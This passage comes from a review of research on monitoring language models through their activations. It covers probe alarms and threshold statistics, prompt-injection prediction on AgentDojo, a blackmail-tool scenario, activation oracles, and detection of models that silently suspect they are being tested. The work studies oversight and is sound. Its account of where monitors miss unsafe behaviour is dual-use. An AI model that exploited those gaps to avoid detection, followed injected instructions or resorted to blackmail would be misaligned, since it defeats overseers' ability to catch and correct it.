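*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested this idea by predicting whether a model would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. The researchers began with the intermediate results that a model needs to reach the right answer. To judge whether a price lies between $3 and $8, for example, a model would need to determine whether it is above $3 and whether it is below $8.

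One method uses activation patching to check whether the model has computed these results. The other reads them with a probe and uses their values to predict whether the answer will be right. Both worked well on familiar inputs, and on unfamiliar ones they beat methods that chose features without regard to their causal role.

This is encouraging for overseers, but the methods require researchers to know which intermediate results to look for, which is much easier for a price range than for deception. A causal effect can also be specific to the inputs used to find it. The image neurons that Li, Zhang and colleagues found strongly affected refusals on one set of images and hardly at all on another, while the text neurons affected refusals on new questions in all ten models. When two sites can be read equally well, a developer has some reason to prefer the one that also changes the behaviour,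 if its effect holds on inputs unlike those used to find it.

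## What must be shown before a reading may trigger an alarm?

A monitor can rank dangerous cases above harmless ones very well and still fail as an alarm. One probe that Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5%. An auditor therefore needs evidence about how the probe performs at its chosen threshold, and about whether it predicts what the model will do or only detects the situation the model is in.

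### Three levels of claim

Gao distinguishes three claims that a developer can make about a probe. The weakest is that the information is accessible, which requires only that the probe ranks new cases well. The next is that the probe is predictive beyond the visible history, which requires that adding it improves on a capable monitor that reads only the text available at the same moment. Activations contain no information beyond the full input, so such a gain reflects the limits of the text monitor rather than privileged access to the model's intentions.

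The strongest claim about a probe is that it is valid as an alarm. To support this claim, the developer must set the threshold on separate cases, then show on new cases that the alarm stays within its false-alarm limit and catches enough of the unsafe ones. The test needs enough harmless and unsafe cases to measure both rates.

### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate per reading can be very different from the rate per task. Suppose a probe reads an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) ten times during a harmless task, and each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

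1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, a harmless task with 20 readings has a 64.2% chance of at least one false alarm. If the readings are not independent, the rate for ten readings can be anywhere from 5%, when the false alarms always coincide, to 50%, when they never do. A developer who wants to limit interrupted tasks therefore has to set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task.

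The developer also needs enough harmless tasks to set the threshold. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The most cautious choice is to raise an alarm only above the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. This threshold is too low only if all m tasks came from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless tasks, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. That probability is 5.1% with 58 tasks and 4.9% with 59, so the developer needs at least 59. If the maximum false-alarm rate is 10% instead, the developer needs at least 29. With fewer tasks than required, Gao's rule is to set no threshold and raise no alarms.

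A certified threshold can miss every dangerous task even when the AUROC is high. Suppose 98 of 100 harmless tasks score below 3, the other two score 10, and every dangerous task scores 5. The AUROC is 0.98. With 100 harmless tasks, Gao's method puts the 5% threshold at the second-highest harmless score, which is 10, above every dangerous task's score.

### Four monitors under test

Gao applied these standards in four settings. In the first, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes requests. In the second, it predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse. In the third, which used the AgentDojo benchmark, it predicted whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instructions contained in a tool result. In the fourth, it predicted whether an agent would fail at tasks in web-based business software. The table shows the results for monitors that combined activations with visible text.

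| Setting | AUROC | Caught at 5% threshold | Caught at 10% threshold | Actual false alarms at 10% threshold | Highest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% | Predictive |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% | Predictive |
| Injected instructions | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% | Accessible |
| Business software | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | – | Accessible |

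Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. At the 5% threshold, the text monitors alone caught 38% of high-stakes requests and 61% of refusals. But the text monitor for high-stakes requests used only word patterns, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. Neither combined monitor reached Gao's target of catching 80% at both thresholds. Gao had also seen earlier results on both benchmarks and had not decided in advance how many test cases a valid alarm would need.

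Gao ran each injected-instruction case ten times, because a real system might retry a task. Of the 82 cases tested, 75 included at least one safe attempt, 38 at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 both. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt crossed the threshold, and as caught if any unsafe attempt did. At the 10% threshold, the probe with an AUROC of 0.922, which read the average activation over the whole request, caught 4 of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. One reason the AUROC is such a poor guide to the alarm's performance is that it compares individual attempts, whereas the alarm budget applies to cases.

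Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, caught 2 of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% threshold. At the 10% threshold, it raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). If the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold, that many false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time, so the two sets probably differed. The text monitor also caught only 2 cases at the 5% threshold, so the low detection rate was not specific to activations. The number of retries also mattered. When Gao counted only the first attempt and set a new threshold, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases.

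In the business software, the monitor took 2,237 readings during the test, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for setting a threshold, too few even for a 10% false-alarm rate. The monitor therefore raised no alarms at all, so its lack of false alarms does not show that it worked.

Choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can also be a mistake. When Gao trained a refusal probe for low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5% threshold made detection worse.

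These four settings do not show how often probes fail in practice. None of the monitors reached the highest level, so we also have no example of one that passes. The amount of evidence needed depends on what the alarm does. If 10 of 10,000 tasks are unsafe, a monitor that catches 80% of them and flags 5% of the safe tasks will raise 8 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. That could be acceptable for the first stage of a cascade such as Anthropic's, where a second monitor checks each alarm, but not for a system that stops tasks automatically.

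### Does the probe foresee the action?

To stop an agent before it does harm, an alarm has to predict the action. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested three methods that seemed promising for this, and each failed at least one control.

The first method used a direction in the model's activations that distinguished a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. The control applied the method's threshold where an alarm would matter. The reading did not cross it in any of 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in any of 342 cases where the model continued along an unsafe path. Fine-tuning can leave a constant mark on a model's activations, and a direction that detects this mark can separate the two versions perfectly without showing when either will misbehave.

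The second method used probes on Llama-3.1-8B that read the last token of an unsafe prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer. Features there identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (0.999), but the best probe for the model's future behaviour had an AUROC of only 0.801. The probe was right only 5.1 percentage points more often than one control, which always predicted the more common outcome.

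Another control tested probes on a subject area they had not been trained on. This prevents a probe from scoring well just by detecting the subject and relying on how common unsafe answers are in it. In five of the six combinations of training and test area, the probes showed no positive transfer.

The third method used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool for blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of emotion. But when two prompts began identically, the model's states were indistinguishable until the prompts differed. A reading taken before the decisive information appears can therefore indicate, at best, a risk that both situations share. This control is not evidence that the directions are poor, because identical openings must produce identical states in a transformer.

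Fomin and colleagues also steered Gemma with unrelated directions, for cats, weather, sports and geography. The comparison weakened the evidence that steering with emotions had a specific effect. Unrelated directions are a stricter control than a random direction, which may have little effect because the model doesn't use it.

### Detecting, adding and removing

Other readings do predict behaviour. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found one in Llama-3.3-70B and tested separately whether it detects the behaviour, whether adding it produces the behaviour, and whether removing it stops the behaviour. The prompts asked for mildly objectionable text, such as a message with an unkind premise, and the model replied to 42 of 100 with a clarifying question instead of an answer.

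| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Probe the last token of the prompt, before the model writes | Up to 87% balanced accuracy (50% is chance) |
| Add (sufficiency) | Add the difference-of-means direction at layer 40 | Clarifying questions rose from 40% to 86%, or fell to 0% when subtracting it |
| Remove (necessity) | Remove each activation's component along the direction at all 80 layers | Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 of 50 prompts, and from 23 to 5 of the other 50 |

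The controls qualify the first two results. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had written none of the replies, reached 72% accuracy on the same prompts, so much of the larger model's result may reflect how ambiguous each prompt was. The strongest push was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, and Jalal-Kamali did not compare it with a push in a random direction. Pushes a quarter as strong moved the share of clarifying questions to 50% and 16%. The removal result is the more convincing of the two causal tests, because removing a random direction left the behaviour almost unchanged.

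Removing one direction from a model's activations does not show whether the model needs the information that a probe reads along that direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with an activation that stores the same fact twice, h = (y, y). Suppose y is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a harmless one, and the probe reads the first number. Removing the direction the probe reads leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number.

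Suppose a model stores the same information in two numbers, and an edit removes the first. If later layers use the first number, the behaviour stops even though the information is still there. If they use the second, the behaviour continues even though it depends on that information. Jiang found such copies in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every setting checked.

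Jiang proposes training a new probe after each removal, removing its direction too, and continuing until no linear probe beats chance. The developer then compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy, which suggested that they hardly used the information. Removing the full set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their accuracy in nine of ten settings, compared with at most 3.9% for random directions. The removal was often incomplete, because some probes still beat chance after 100 directions had been removed.

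An alarm that only calls a reviewer needs to pass only the detection test, on new cases and at a fixed threshold. If the alarm also triggers an edit, the developer must show that the edit changes the behaviour. An overseer who only wants to stop a behaviour can judge the edit by how much it reduces that behaviour. The new probe matters when a developer claims that a model no longer has some information or never used it.

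### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it "Is the model hiding information?" without first training a probe. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which developed a general version of the method, lists unreliability and poor calibration as important limitations.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released oracles for Qwen3 on safety tasks, and a judge rated 49.4% of one set of answers as vague or generic. Much of an oracle's training consists of identifying words near an activation, so it can often answer by reconstructing the nearby text. To rule this out, the researchers gave the model two versions of each problem, one complete and one missing essential information. They then selected 54 phrases, such as "That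 means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning on both versions. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same classification in both cases, and it never identified what was missing.

In another test, the researchers edited the model's reasoning so that the model changed course for a different reason, while the words the oracle read stayed the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before those words. Oracles did better at noticing weak steering. When they steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

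An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles sometimes revealed more when they received no activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, therefore recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

Some poor results come from the way researchers score the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a sycophancy test on which an oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No". When researchers instead compared its scores for "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. Improved training made oracles less vague, but they still hallucinated frequently.

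Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked oracles to name a word that a model had learned to keep secret. The oracles' stated confidence was useless. One oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. Agreement among 20 repeated samples was a better guide, at 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Scoring every word on a list of candidates worked better still, but an auditor will often have no such list. Further training is not a safe remedy either, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on a model with a secret can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

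A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. One language model writes the description, another tries to reconstruct the activation from it, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if the description of any of 50 tokens showed this suspicion. This gives each transcript 50 chances to raise a false alarm, but the rule flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, both of which were about designing evaluations. Even if it had flagged none, 50 transcripts would be too few to show that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

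The descriptions contain real information, but much of what they say is invented. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. An unsupported claim could still be right about the model's internal state, but the auditor cannot tell from the description whether it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust recurring themes more than specific details and to confirm what they find with other methods.

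*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders help to predict a model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. Another model had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour, and the tools gave it no advantage over the transcript alone. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so they can suggest what to investigate, but using them to trigger an alarm requires a separate test.

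### An audit record for one monitor

Gao asks developers to specify eight things before testing: the target, the visible information, which cases count as the same, the timing, the unit of alarm, the comparison monitor, the threshold and the costs. The record below lists these for Gao's main probe for injected instructions, along with the site, the results and the causal tests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
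| Site | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 (counted from 0), last token of the first request after the injected tool result |
| Target | The agent carries out the injected instructions |
| Timing | Before the agent's next action |
| Visible information | All text up to and including the tool result |
| Separation of cases | Training, threshold-setting and test cases share no user tasks |
| Unit of alarm | One case, attempted ten times |
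| Comparison monitor | Word patterns, tool details and three forecasts from a model with 14 billion parameters |
| Thresholds | Second-highest (5%) and fifth-highest (10%) score among 100 harmless cases |
| Result at 5% | False alarms in 0 of 75 cases (95% interval 0% to 4.8%); caught 2 of 38 (0.6% to 17.8%) |
| Result at 10% | False alarms in 14 of 75 cases (10.6% to 29.3%); caught 20 of 38 (35.8% to 69.0%) |
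| Gain over visible text | None; adding the probe lowered the number caught from 2 to 1 at 5% and changed no decision on unsafe cases at 10% |
| Adding or removing the direction | Not tested |
| Cost | Recording the layer takes at most 0.067% longer; cost of reviews and wrongly stopped tasks not measured |
| Verdict | Accessible; not valid as an alarm |

The failures at the two thresholds need different remedies. At the 10% threshold, the developer should first collect harmless cases more like those the agent will meet in use, then set a new threshold. At the 5% threshold, the false-alarm rate was acceptable, but the probe missed nearly all the unsafe cases. More harmless cases would make that threshold more precise, but the developer probably needs a probe that separates the highest-scoring harmless cases from the unsafe ones.
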